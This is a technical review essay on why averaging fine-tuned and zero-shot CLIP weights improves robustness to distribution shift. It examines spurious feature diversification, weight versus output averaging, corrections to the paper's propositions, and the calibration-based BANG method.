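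In one test, Leng and colleagues use a two-class digit task from the original work on invariant risk minimization. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but mostly indicates the wrong class in the test images. With ordinary training of the final classifier, DOREEN's features raised accuracy from 12.4% to 17.7%, still far worse than guessing. With V-REx, one of the invariance methods, accuracy was 66.0% on ordinary features and 69.6% on DOREEN's. The richer features added a few points in both cases, but only the invariance method made the classifier usable. Diversification should fail on this task because a single cue dominates and it reverses. Leng and colleagues accordingly use a later step to select the invariant features from a diverse set, while Lin and colleagues would keep the spurious ones and let them dilute each other.

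Gains on real data were modest. With V-REx, DOREEN scored about 1.6 points higher than ordinary features on satellite images and 1.7 points higher on wildlife-camera pictures. It gained 6.4 points on tissue slides from new hospitals, but scores there varied by about that much between runs.

Leng and colleagues also joined the features of two ordinary networks with different random starts. The pair did better than a single network but worse than DOREEN, and its features became less diverse during training. Random starts seem a fairly weak source of diversity, which might partly explain why 16 networks left so much of MultiColorMNIST unused.

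### Features unrelated to the label

All of this work assumes that a network learns a feature because it helps predict the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, found that networks also learn features that don't help predict it, and that these features cause separate failures.

They first took pretrained encoders, including CLIP's, and trained a new network of the same architecture to reproduce each encoder's output on the training images. The copies did about as well as the originals on unshifted data. But on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the pretrained ones, and on wildlife-camera pictures they closed even less. Spurious correlations can't easily explain the remaining gap, because any in the original's features should have affected both the original and the copy.

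Their explanation starts from the fact that a unit in a network typically responds more to one class than to the others. If a unit responds mainly to dogs, training adjusts it mainly on pictures of dogs, which also contain backgrounds. Even if the same backgrounds are equally common behind cats, too few cat pictures affect the unit to cancel them out, so it learns to respond to some of the background along with the dog. This does no harm until the backgrounds change. Then the unit responds too strongly or too weakly to the dog itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in a two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, and that it doesn't happen in a linear one.

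The toy model of Lin and colleagues does not include such features. Each of its features is associated with some class, and a linear classifier sums their contributions, so a background unrelated to the label in training would contribute nothing. In a real network, it could still distort the contributions of the good features. Averaging two networks might reduce this distortion if they had learned different backgrounds. But if a new camera or country changes every background at once, both networks could have errors in the same direction, and their average would too.

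## Why averaging weights can differ from averaging outputs

The experiments with coloured digits averaged the outputs of two networks, but WiSE-FT averages their weights. Lin and colleagues, citing Wortsman's group and others, note that weight averaging has tended to do better on shifted data, even though output averaging runs both networks. They call this result mysterious and describe their explanation of it as the first. The explanation depends on a simple fact about multiplication, and it works only if the two models overlap in the right way.

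### Features that both models use

In the toy model, a network has two layers, a mask Φ and a linear classifier w. The mask marks each available feature as used (1) or ignored (0), and training then fits w to the used features. Different features don't interfere, so each feature a model uses adds one point to the score of the class it indicates. An invariant feature always indicates the true class. A spurious feature does so in training, but on shifted data it indicates a random class with probability p.

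The score is a product of the classifier and the mask, and the two kinds of averaging treat products differently. For models 1 and 2 and an input x, the scores are:

output averaging: ½ (w₁ · xΦ₁ + w₂ · xΦ₂)

weight averaging: ¼ (w₁ + w₂) · x(Φ₁ + Φ₂)

Multiplying out the second line gives four products. Two pair a model's classifier with the same model's mask, as in output averaging. The other two are cross terms, which pair one model's classifier with the other model's mask. If only one model uses a feature, the cross terms add nothing for that feature, because the other model's classifier has no weights for it. If both models use it, the cross terms add as much as the other two products.

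Leaving out the fractions, a shared feature therefore counts 4 under weight averaging and 2 under output averaging, while an unshared feature counts 1 under both. Putting the fractions back makes it easier to see what has happened to each feature's original strength:

| | Output averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that both models use | 1 | 1 |
| Feature that only one model uses | 1/2 | 1/4 |

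Weight averaging weakens the unshared features more than output averaging does, without strengthening the shared ones. Averaging the masks halves the unshared features, and averaging the classifiers halves them again. The same thing happens in the tiny network from earlier, with output b · a · x. If one model has a = b = 1 and the other has a = b = 0, averaging the outputs gives x/2, but averaging the weights gives x/4. When two models share no features, everything shrinks by the same factor, so the two methods make identical predictions.

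For the brown dog on grass, output averaging halved each misleading cue from 0.6 to 0.3 and gave scores of [0.4, 0.3, 0.3] for dog, cow and camel. In a two-layer model of this kind, weight averaging would give [0.4, 0.15, 0.15], increasing the lead for "dog" from 0.1 to 0.25. It would also classify the image correctly if the misleading cues were worth 1.0, which was too strong for output averaging.

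Weight averaging can also do worse than output averaging. Suppose one model recognises a dog by its head and the other by its legs, and each feature adds 0.6 to the "dog" score. Both models also associate grass with cows, so grass adds 0.4 to "cow". For a dog on grass, each model gives scores of [0.6, 0.4, 0] for dog, cow and a third class. Averaging the outputs gives the same scores, so the prediction is still correct. Under weight averaging, the head and legs add only 0.15 each, while grass still adds 0.4. The scores become [0.3, 0.4, 0], and the averaged model misclassifies the dog as a cow. Such severe cases must be rare in WiSE-FT, because the averaged model seldom misclassifies an image that both models get right.

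Compared with output averaging, then, weight averaging makes less use of the cues that differ between the models and concentrates the prediction on what they share. Its advantage over output averaging can't come from spurious feature diversification, even within the theory. It has to come from the shared features being mostly good ones. (A rival account takes this further and holds that averaging keeps only the shared features.)

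### An example small enough to count

Lin and colleagues work through a case in which each model uses two invariant and three spurious features, and the two models have one of each kind in common. Together they use three invariant features and five spurious ones. Leaving out the fractions again, the points are:

| | Output averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| All invariant features together | 4 | 6 |
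| The shared spurious feature | 2 | 4 |
| Each of the four unshared spurious features | 1 | 1 |

If p = 0.9 and the picture shows a dog, each spurious feature indicates "dog" with probability 0.4, "cow" with probability 0.3 and "camel" with probability 0.3. If the shared spurious feature indicates "dog", averaging weights and averaging outputs both give the right answer, whatever the other spurious features indicate.

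Suppose the shared feature indicates "cow" instead. Then "cow" starts two points behind "dog" under either method (2 against 4, or 4 against 6). It wins if at least three more of the unshared features indicate "cow" than "dog", which has a probability of 4.05%, and ties if the difference is exactly two, which has a probability of 9.18%. Counting a tie as half an error gives an error rate of 8.64% in this case. The shared feature indicates one of the two wrong classes 60% of the time, so the overall error rate is 5.18% and the accuracy of weight averaging is 94.8%.

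Output averaging makes all of these errors and can fail in one more case. When the shared feature indicates "cow" and all four unshared ones indicate "camel", "camel" has four points. Under output averaging "dog" also has four points, so the two tie, but under weight averaging "dog" has six and wins. This case lowers the accuracy of output averaging to 94.6%.

For general p, the same count gives:

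weight averaging: 1 − 4p⁴/81 − 8p⁵/243

output averaging: 1 − 4p⁴/81 − 9p⁵/243

The paper's proposition on this example (Proposition 5) swaps the two formulas, which would make output averaging the better method. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's table of simulations lists theoretical accuracies of 0.948 for weight averaging and 0.946 for output averaging. The simulated accuracies were 0.943 and 0.940.

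The example ranks the two methods in the correct order, which supports the argument, but it is weak evidence because the advantage is only a quarter of a percentage point and comes from how one tie is broken. Overlap between the models' features matters far more. Two models of the same size with no features in common would reach 97.3% accuracy under either method, so sharing one feature of each kind lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points under both methods. Each model alone gets 86.5%.

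### A formula for larger models

With more features, counting every case becomes tedious, and Lin and colleagues use an approximation. Let N_v and N_s be the numbers of invariant and spurious features that the two models use, added together so that a shared feature counts twice. Let n_vo and n_so be the numbers of invariant and spurious features they share. The accuracies on shifted data are then approximately:

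output averaging: F( [(1 − p)N_s + N_v] / √(N_s + 2n_so) )

weight averaging: F( [(1 − p)(N_s + 2n_so) + N_v + 2n_vo] / √(N_s + 14n_so) )

F is an increasing function that depends on p and the number of classes, so the method with the larger fraction is more accurate. The numerator is the average lead of the true class over a wrong class, in points. The denominator measures how much that lead varies across shifts.

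Shared invariant features appear only in the numerator of the weight-averaging formula, so they can only help. Shared spurious features appear in both the numerator and the denominator. They raise the average lead a little but make it much less predictable. Each one has weight 4, so it contributes 4² = 16 to the variance and replaces two separate entries that would have contributed 1 each. The 14 in the formula is the net increase, 4² − 2. Under output averaging, the net increase is 2² − 2 = 2.

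F comes from a Gaussian distribution, so the formulas only work when there are enough features for the lead to be roughly Gaussian. They fail on the small example above, where the fractions are 1.52 for weight averaging and 1.63 for output averaging, which puts the two methods in the wrong order.

The formulas are better suited to a larger simulated case, which also gives a clearer result. Each model used 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and the two models shared 4 invariant features and 1 spurious feature. At p = 0.9, the fractions are 3.02 for weight averaging and 2.16 for output averaging. In the simulations, weight averaging reached 99.9% and output averaging 98.9%, compared with about 94% for each model alone. Weight averaging can therefore have a real advantage when the models share most of their invariant features and almost none of their spurious ones.

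### How much more overlap is needed

Proposition 6 in the paper turns this into a rule for two models of the same size, each with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features. Write ρ_v for the fraction of a model's invariant features that the other model also uses, and ρ_s for the same fraction of its spurious features. According to the printed rule, weight averaging is more accurate than output averaging when

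ρ_v / ρ_s > 3(1 − p)n_s / n_v

and otherwise it is no better.

The printed rule can't be right. For two identical models with 10 invariant and 20 spurious features and p = 0.9, both fractions are 1, so their ratio is 1, and the printed threshold is 0.6. The rule therefore implies that weight averaging is strictly more accurate than output averaging. But averaging either the weights or the outputs of two identical models gives back the same model, so the two methods must be equally accurate.

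The correct condition follows from the paper's own formulas. Weight averaging has the larger fraction when

1 + [(1 − p)n_s ρ_s + n_v ρ_v] / [(1 − p)n_s + n_v] > √( (1 + 7ρ_s) / (1 + ρ_s) )

When ρ_s is small, the right-hand side is about 1 + 3ρ_s, and the condition simplifies to

ρ_v / ρ_s > 3 + 2(1 − p)n_s / n_v

For the models just described, the threshold is 3.4 instead of 0.6. The threshold falls as the overlap grows, so the table uses the full condition to show how many of their invariant features two such models must share before weight averaging becomes the better method.

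| Spurious features shared | Invariant features that must be shared | According to the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 27% | 6% |
| 25% | 53% | 15% |
| 50% | 78% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% |

Under the printed rule, weight averaging could win even if real models shared a larger fraction of their spurious features than of their invariant ones. Under the corrected condition, it can win only if they share a larger fraction of their invariant features, for any n_v, n_s or p. When the models share few of their spurious features, the shared fraction of invariant features must be at least three times the shared fraction of spurious ones.

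### Do models share more of the good features?

Lin and colleagues conjecture that two fine-tuned models will probably learn different spurious features, because there are many and each model learns only a limited number of them. They also expect the models to share some invariant features, because there are few of these and several studies suggest that fine-tuning always picks up some of them, whatever spurious features are present. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this and call for more research.

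If models picked features at random, the conjecture would be quite safe. The expected overlap would equal the fraction of the pool that each model uses. Two models that each use 20 out of 1,000 spurious features would share about 2% of them, and two that each use 10 out of 12 invariant features would share about 83%. This is well past any threshold in the table.

But networks tend to learn the easiest features rather than a random selection. MultiColorMNIST is a discouraging example, because the networks there apparently didn't learn the only invariant feature, the digit's shape, and may have learned some of the same color patches. If so, they shared more spurious features than invariant ones.

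WiSE-FT raises a different problem because the fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the zero-shot model and initially shares all its features, both invariant and spurious. Their final overlap depends on which features fine-tuning removes or adds, and a random-selection assumption predicts that poorly. The condition is also fairly hard to meet when overlap is high. If half of the spurious features remain in both models, nearly four-fifths of the invariant ones must too.

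### An indirect test

The conjecture is hard to test directly because the features that two real models share are difficult to count, and there is no suitable pretrained model for the coloured digits.

Lin and colleagues tried to get around this by using the same pair of models, zero-shot CLIP and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, on two groups of datasets. The first group was the five ImageNet variants. Both models should have learned good features for these classes, so they should share invariant features. The second group had four datasets with quite different classes: Places365 (365 types of scene), Stanford Cars (196 car models), DTD (47 kinds of texture) and Food101 (101 kinds of food). Lin and colleagues reasoned that a model learns little about invariant features for these classes from fine-tuning on ImageNet, so ρ_v should be close to zero and weight averaging should have no advantage.

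The results matched both predictions. Weight averaging beat output averaging on the ImageNet variants, but not on the other four datasets.

This is encouraging, but other explanations fit it about as well. The assumption that ρ_v is close to zero is doubtful, because the fine-tuned model began as CLIP, with CLIP's features for cars and food. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may have damaged those features, but it is unlikely to have removed nearly all of them, and the fine-tuned model would share any that remained with the zero-shot model.

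The final layer is another possible explanation. A classifier for ImageNet's classes can't name car models, so the test on Stanford Cars must have used a different final layer, presumably one built from CLIP's captions. If the two networks shared that layer (w₁ = w₂), the cross terms in the toy model would add up to the same score as the ordinary terms, and the two methods would give identical results however much the features overlap. Other layers in a full network could still make the methods differ, but this source of difference would be missing from exactly the datasets where the advantage disappeared.

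A more direct test might be to pretrain a network on coloured digits, fine-tune two copies so that training favours a chosen set of patches in each, and compare weight averaging with output averaging as the number of patches common to both copies rises. Lin and colleagues leave weight averaging on MultiColorMNIST to future work.

### From the toy model to a real network

The toy model's first layer can only switch features on or off, which is far from how CLIP works. Lin and colleagues connect the toy model to real networks by expanding the output of a two-layer ReLU network near its pretrained weights. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero.

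Let A₀ and B₀ be the pretrained weights of the first and second layers, and let ΔA and ΔB be the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. As long as these changes don't switch any unit on or off, the output is

f(x) = B₀h + [ΔB h + B₀ D ΔA x] + ΔB D ΔA x

where h is the pretrained first layer's output and D is a matrix that keeps the active units and removes the others. If some units do switch, there is an additional error, which they argue is small after fine-tuning.

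The first term is the pretrained network's output. Each term in brackets contains only one of the changes, so averaging the weights has the same effect on it as averaging the outputs. The last term multiplies a change in one layer by a change in the other, and it is the only term for which the two methods give different results. It has the same form as the toy model, with ΔB in place of the classifier and ΔA in place of the mask.

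Subtracting the two averages for a pair of fine-tuned models, and simplifying, gives

output average − weight average = ¼ (ΔB₁ − ΔB₂) D (ΔA₁ − ΔA₂) x

The two methods therefore agree if the models have the same weights in either layer. Wortsman and colleagues likewise noted that the two methods give identical predictions when only the final layer is fine-tuned.

A toy model suggests that the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs is usually small. Suppose the tiny network b · a · x has pretrained weights a = b = 1, and fine-tuning raises both to 1.2. For x = 1, the two models give 1 and 1.44. Output averaging gives 1.22 and weight averaging gives 1.21, so the choice of averaging method changes the output by 0.01, while fine-tuning changed it by 0.44. The effect on accuracy could still be noticeable, because small differences in scores can decide close cases and a network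 with many layers has many such products. But the toy model treats the product as the whole network, whereas near the pretrained weights it is only a minor correction.

Applying the expansion to WiSE-FT raises a more serious problem. One of the two models WiSE-FT averages is the pretrained model, so its changes are zero in both layers. In terms of the toy model, it has no features, so the fine-tuned model's changes have nothing to overlap with and both cross terms vanish. Weight averaging then keeps a quarter of the fine-tuned model's product term, while output averaging keeps half of it.

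The argument about shared features therefore doesn't carry over to WiSE-FT by this route. It better suits averaging several models fine-tuned from the same starting point, since their changes can overlap. Expanding around some other point far from both models wouldn't make the argument work for WiSE-FT, because the changes would be large, many units would switch, and the approximation would break down. Shrinking the product term might still help on shifted data if that term contains much of what fine-tuning gets wrong, but that explanation wouldn't depend on which features the two models share.

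### Does the average combine both models' features?

The theory holds only if averaging two models' weights produces a network that uses features from both. Linear mode connectivity doesn't show this, because it concerns only the loss. The loss could stay low all along the line between the two models even if the averaged networks kept only the features the models share.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, introduced a stronger condition, which they call layerwise linear feature connectivity. It applies to a layer's feature map, meaning all the values that the layer produces for an input. In the formal definition that *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) gives, two networks have this property if

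Zˡ((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, x) = (1 − α) Zˡ(θ₀, x) + α Zˡ(θ₁, x)

for every layer l, every input x in the dataset and every α from 0 to 1, where Zˡ(θ, x) is the feature map of layer l in the network with weights θ. In words, averaging the weights also averages what every layer computes. Zhou and colleagues report that trained networks can have this property, and *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* adds that researchers have observed it alongside linear mode connectivity.

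This is good support for the idea of dilution. If a unit responds to grass in only one of the two networks, it responds half as strongly in their equal average. Neither network's features disappear, but each cue that only one of them uses loses some influence. Good features that only one network uses are diluted too, since the condition applies to both invariant and spurious features.

However, the same property leaves little for the bilinear argument to explain. If the condition held exactly in the last layer, whose values are the logits, the weight-averaged network would produce exactly the mean of the two networks' logits and could never do better than output averaging. The toy model satisfies the condition in its first layer but not in its second, where an unshared feature has a quarter of its original strength instead of half. Real networks presumably satisfy it only approximately, so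 the two methods can still differ somewhat. But a closer match to the condition strengthens the evidence for dilution while weakening the case that averaging weights has any special benefit.

Weight averaging may also limit how diverse the two models can be. Fine-tuned language models can settle in separate regions, which *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* links to different ways of generalising. If this holds more widely, two models can be averaged only when they already solve the task in a similar way, and averaging would ruin the pairs with the most different cues.

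This weakens the link between WiSE-FT and the coloured-digit experiments, where the diversity came from separate random initialisations. Output averaging can exploit that kind of diversity, but weight averaging generally can't. The theory could still hold, though. Two models might follow the same general strategy but use many different cues, and results on language tasks may not apply to CLIP. On ImageNet, no loss barrier separates the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and their accuracies on shifted data differ too much for them to rely on exactly the same features.

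## Overconfident fine-tuned models and balanced averaging

The weight average loses some correct answers on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence. Their remedy, balanced averaging (BANG), uses a less confident fine-tuned model and raises mean accuracy on the five shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. It is hard to tell whether lower confidence caused the improvement, because the same change in training also makes the fine-tuned model more accurate.

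### How one model can dominate the average

In the toy model, a network's scores are the product of its mask and its classifier, so multiplying both by a factor λ multiplies every score by λ². The network's predictions stay the same, because the highest score is still the highest, but its confidence changes. For example, softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, gives the leading class a probability of 58% when the scores are 2, 1 and 1. With λ = √5, the scores become 10, 5 and 5, and the probability rises to 99%.

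The factor makes a difference once the network is averaged with another one. If only the second model is scaled, the weight average has the scores

¼ (w₁ + λw₂) · x(Φ₁ + λΦ₂)

If the two models share no features, each feature of the first model counts 1 and each feature of the second counts λ².

Proposition 4 in the paper works out the cost for two models that each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. The accuracies on shifted data are:

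λ = 1: 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729

λ > √5: 1 − 2p³/27 − 5p⁶/243

At p = 0.9, this is a drop from 97.3% to 93.5%. The threshold is √5 because the unscaled model can put the right class ahead by at most five points, when all five of its features indicate that class. If the scaled model's three spurious features all indicate the same wrong class, they outweigh its two invariant features and put that class ahead by λ² points. Once λ² exceeds 5, the unscaled model can never correct this mistake.

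The proposition covers only balanced models and very unbalanced ones, but the same counting gives the accuracies in between.

| λ | Accuracy of the average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.41 | 97.3% |
| 1.41 to 1.73 | 96.0% |
| 1.73 to 2 | 94.6% |
| 2 to 2.24 | 93.9% |
| Above 2.24 | 93.5% |

In this example, a mild imbalance does not reduce the average's accuracy, and even an extreme one leaves it well above the 86.5% that each model reaches alone. The result for extreme imbalance depends on the toy model's whole-number scores. Each model alone has a tie for first place in 16.2% of cases, and a second model can break a tie however small its scores are. Real networks almost never produce exact ties, so if one model is dominant enough, the average should be only as accurate as that model alone.

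The two models in this example are also equally good, whereas in WiSE-FT the more confident model is usually the worse one on shifted data. Lin and colleagues give a different example in an appendix that is closer to WiSE-FT. The zero-shot model uses two invariant and four spurious features, the fine-tuned model uses one invariant and six spurious features, and they share none. Counting the cases at p = 0.9 gives an accuracy of 84.3% for the zero-shot model and 65.0% for the fine-tuned one. If λ scales the fine-tuned model, their average does as follows:

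| λ | Accuracy of the average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 87.7% |
| 1.2 | 85.5% |
| 1.5 | 79.3% |

Imbalance does far more harm here. Once λ passes about 1.22, the average is worse than the zero-shot model alone.

The table also shows that scaling the fine-tuned model down to two-thirds works better than giving the two models equal scales. Its features are less reliable than the zero-shot model's, so they should count for less. Calibration (a match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) may therefore be a better aim than balance. On ImageNet-A, a calibrated fine-tuned model would be about 37% confident on average and a calibrated zero-shot model about 50%, so the fine-tuned model would probably have less influence.

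### How overconfident the fine-tuned model is

Lin and colleagues define a model's confidence on an image as the largest probability it gives to any class. They compared the model's mean confidence on each dataset with its accuracy. The two roughly matched for zero-shot CLIP, but the fine-tuned model was overconfident, especially on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, its mean confidence was over 70%, while its accuracy was 37%.

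The paper also reports margins, because mean confidence doesn't show which model prevails when the zero-shot and fine-tuned models disagree. A margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any wrong class, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. On images that the zero-shot model gets right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong, the two margins add up to a negative number on average, so the fine-tuned model tends to be wrong by more than the zero-shot model is right. This is more direct evidence that the fine-tuned model dominates, although adding probabilities only approximates averaging the weights.

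These measurements are hard to reconcile with Wortsman and colleagues' explanation of WiSE-FT, in which the zero-shot model has the larger gap between its top two scores on shifted data and so usually determines the combined prediction when the two models disagree. The most likely reason is that their two models differed only in the last layer. Fine-tuning the whole network gives it many more ways to fit the training images with near certainty, and that certainty may carry over to images it misclassifies. If so, their explanation doesn't extend to the end-to-end fine-tuned models that WiSE-FT normally uses.

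### Why a temperature does not fix it

The usual fix for overconfidence is to divide a model's scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 5 turns scores of 10, 5 and 5 back into 2, 1 and 1, which lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 58% without changing its prediction. Kumar and colleagues used this method in their 2022 calibrated ensembles. They chose the temperature that made the fine-tuned model's confidence match its accuracy on unshifted data, and averaged the outputs of the two models.

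Lin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on ImageNet corrects the fine-tuned model's confidence on ImageNet but not on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, its confidence was still above 60% while its accuracy was below 40%. This is understandable because the fitting only ensures that the model is about 81% confident on images like those in ImageNet, and those images don't indicate how far its confidence should fall on harder ones.

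A temperature also acts only on a network's final scores, whereas WiSE-FT averages every layer. The closest equivalent for WiSE-FT is to divide the fine-tuned model's last layer by a number before averaging. Lin and colleagues tested this by averaging all the other layers equally and giving the fine-tuned model's last layer a weight of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. With the best of these weights chosen for each shifted test set, mean accuracy was 63.0%, the same as for ordinary WiSE-FT.

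They explain that rescaling the last layer leaves the earlier layers unbalanced. Their toy model doesn't support this explanation. Suppose the second model's mask and classifier are both scaled up by λ, and we divide the classifier by λ² to return the model's scores to their original size. The mask still has a factor of λ and the classifier now has a factor of 1/λ, so each feature that only this model uses counts λ · 1/λ = 1, the same as a feature that only the first model uses. Rescaling the classifier should therefore restore the balance completely, and the experiment should have shown an improvement if this kind of imbalance was the problem.

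The toy model may be too simple. CLIP ViT-B/16 has 12 transformer blocks before its last layer, and their nonlinear operations could prevent the last layer from undoing an earlier imbalance. Alternatively, the experiment may have changed very little. The fine-tuned classifier started as a copy of the zero-shot one, so if fine-tuning changed it only slightly, mixing the two in any proportion would give nearly the same classifier.

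### Balanced averaging

BANG reduces the fine-tuned model's confidence during training, so that the change can affect every layer. It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model on the task with label smoothing, Mixup or both.
2. Average the resulting weights with those of the zero-shot model, as in WiSE-FT.

Both training techniques are older than BANG. In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the true class, so the network can always reduce its loss on a correctly classified image by raising the true class's score further above the others, which makes it more confident.

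Label smoothing sets a lower target. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9 for the true class, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other 999. The loss is now lowest when the true class's score is ahead of each of the others by

ln(0.9 / (0.1/999)) ≈ 9.1

and a larger lead increases the loss.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. If an image is 70% dog and 30% cow, the target is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cow", so the loss penalises the network for giving either label a probability near 1. Mixup also creates new training images, which label smoothing does not.

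Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with the same basic settings as Wortsman and colleagues: 10 epochs, batches of 512 images, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the AdamW optimizer. They tried smoothing values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 and chose 0.10 for their main results. For Mixup, they used the default settings of MMPreTrain, a public toolbox for training image models.

The table shows the accuracy of each weight average in percent.

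| Test set | WiSE-FT | BANG, label smoothing | BANG, Mixup | BANG, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.7 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 53.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| ObjectNet | 57.3 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Mean of the five variants | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

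With both techniques, BANG improves on WiSE-FT on all five shifted sets and loses almost no accuracy on ImageNet. About three-fifths of the total improvement comes from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises by 6.0 points. The other four sets gain just under one point on average. ImageNet-A is deliberately difficult, so it isn't typical of shifted data.

The smoothing value hardly matters. With Mixup, all four values gave a mean of 64.8% or 64.9%. Label smoothing alone gave between 63.4% and 63.9%. The table has no error bars, so the 0.2-point difference between Mixup alone and Mixup with label smoothing may be noise.

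### Lower confidence or a better model?

Label smoothing and Mixup reduce the fine-tuned model's overconfidence on ImageNet and the shifted sets. But they also change its accuracy, and a more accurate model could improve the average even if better calibration had no effect. The table shows how each technique changed the accuracy of the fine-tuned model and of the average, in percentage points.

| Test set | Label smoothing: fine-tuned | Label smoothing: average | Mixup: fine-tuned | Mixup: average |
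|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| ObjectNet | +1.5 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet-A | +1.6 | +3.0 | +7.0 | +5.7 |
| Mean | +0.5 | +0.9 | +3.0 | +1.7 |

Mixup raised the fine-tuned model's mean accuracy from 53.8% to 56.8%, a bigger gain than the averaged model's. On ImageNet-A, where BANG improved most, the fine-tuned model improved by 7 points. These results would be unsurprising even if confidence played no part.

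Label smoothing provides a cleaner test because it did little for the fine-tuned model. A smoothing value of 0.05 lowered that model's mean accuracy from 53.8% to 53.6% but raised the averaged model's from 63.0% to 63.6%. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that lower confidence itself helps, although the effect is small and comes mostly from ImageNet-A.

The ImageNet-R results are a problem for the calibration account. Overconfidence was supposed to be reducing the average's accuracy on this dataset and one other, so a less confident fine-tuned model should have helped. Instead, label smoothing lowered the average's accuracy on ImageNet-R at every smoothing value tested. The fine-tuned model also became less accurate there, which may have outweighed any benefit from its lower confidence.

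Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by scaling down the ordinary fine-tuned model, which they describe as dividing its weights by a number. This raised mean accuracy to 64.1%, which they take as confirmation that better calibration helps. But the formula they used is the WiSE-FT formula, θ₀ + αΔ, where θ₀ is the zero-shot model's weights, Δ is the change fine-tuning made to them, and α is chosen from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Reducing α therefore moves the average toward the zero-shot model.

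The zero-shot model is more accurate than the fine-tuned model on four of the five shifted sets, so moving toward it could help even if the fine-tuned model's confidence were perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues also chose the best α separately for each shifted test set, which requires labelled shifted images. The 64.1% is therefore a best case rather than a score that users of the method could expect.

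The control does show that better-chosen mixing coefficients could provide 1.1 points of BANG's 1.9-point gain without changing the training. BANG still has a practical advantage, because it reaches 64.9% without needing a different α for each test set.

**Correcting the fine-tuned model's mistakes.** Lin and colleagues repeated the margin measurement for BANG. On images that the zero-shot model gets right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong, the sum of the two margins was now positive on average. This is unsurprising because label smoothing and Mixup lower the fine-tuned model's highest probabilities, including those it gives to wrong classes.

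The number of corrected mistakes is more informative. Images in this group that the average classified correctly made up 10.6% of all shifted images with WiSE-FT and 13.4% with BANG. This is an increase of 2.8 points, but total accuracy rose by only 1.9, so BANG must have lost about 0.9 points on other images. BANG seems to follow the zero-shot model more often, which keeps more of that model's correct answers but adds errors on other images. A smaller α would probably have a similar effect.

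Mixup is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. To test whether other forms would also work, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with flipped, rotated or recoloured images instead. None of these reduced overconfidence, and the averages reached only 63.1%, 63.1% and 63.4%.

But none of them improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy much either. Its mean accuracy on the shifted sets was 53.3% with flips or rotations and 54.2% with colour changes, compared with 56.8% with Mixup. The results therefore fit both explanations. A better control would be a fine-tuned model as accurate as the Mixup one and as overconfident as the ordinary one.

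**Comparing models of similar accuracy.** The paper's last appendix comes closest to such a control. Lin and colleagues produced many ordinary fine-tuned models by varying the learning rate, how it declined, and the number of epochs (from 4 to 20). They averaged each one with the zero-shot model and plotted the average's accuracy on shifted data against the fine-tuned model's. The points fell along a curve. BANG was above it, meaning that its average was more accurate than expected from the accuracy of its fine-tuned model.

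This is the strongest evidence that BANG does more than supply a better fine-tuned model. The evidence is weaker if no ordinary model came close to 56.8% on shifted data, because the comparison then relies on extrapolating the curve beyond its data points.

Even a clear gap above the curve wouldn't prove that calibration is the cause, because label smoothing and Mixup could also change which features the network learns. In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view account, a network largely stops learning from images it classifies correctly by a wide margin. Label smoothing and Mixup penalise very wide margins, so these images may keep affecting training and the network may learn more features. BANG might then work by making the fine-tuned model's features more diverse. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the theory of spurious feature diversification at least as well as the calibration account does.

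### Adjusting parts of the update

BANG requires a new fine-tuning run, so it doesn't help someone who has only an ordinary fine-tuned model. A smaller α needs no retraining, but it shrinks every part of the update Δ by the same factor, even though some parts may be worth keeping in full and others may cause most of the harm.

One way to tell them apart is to compare two fine-tuned models. Model Stock, a method that Jang and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the updates of two models and then decides, layer by layer, how much of the result to add to the pretrained weights. The fraction it keeps is

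2c / (1 + c)

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two updates in that layer. If the updates point in the same direction (c = 1), Model Stock keeps the whole average. At c = 0.5, it keeps two-thirds, and if the updates are at right angles, it returns to the pretrained weights. Agreement between the models therefore determines the balance, and confidence plays no part.

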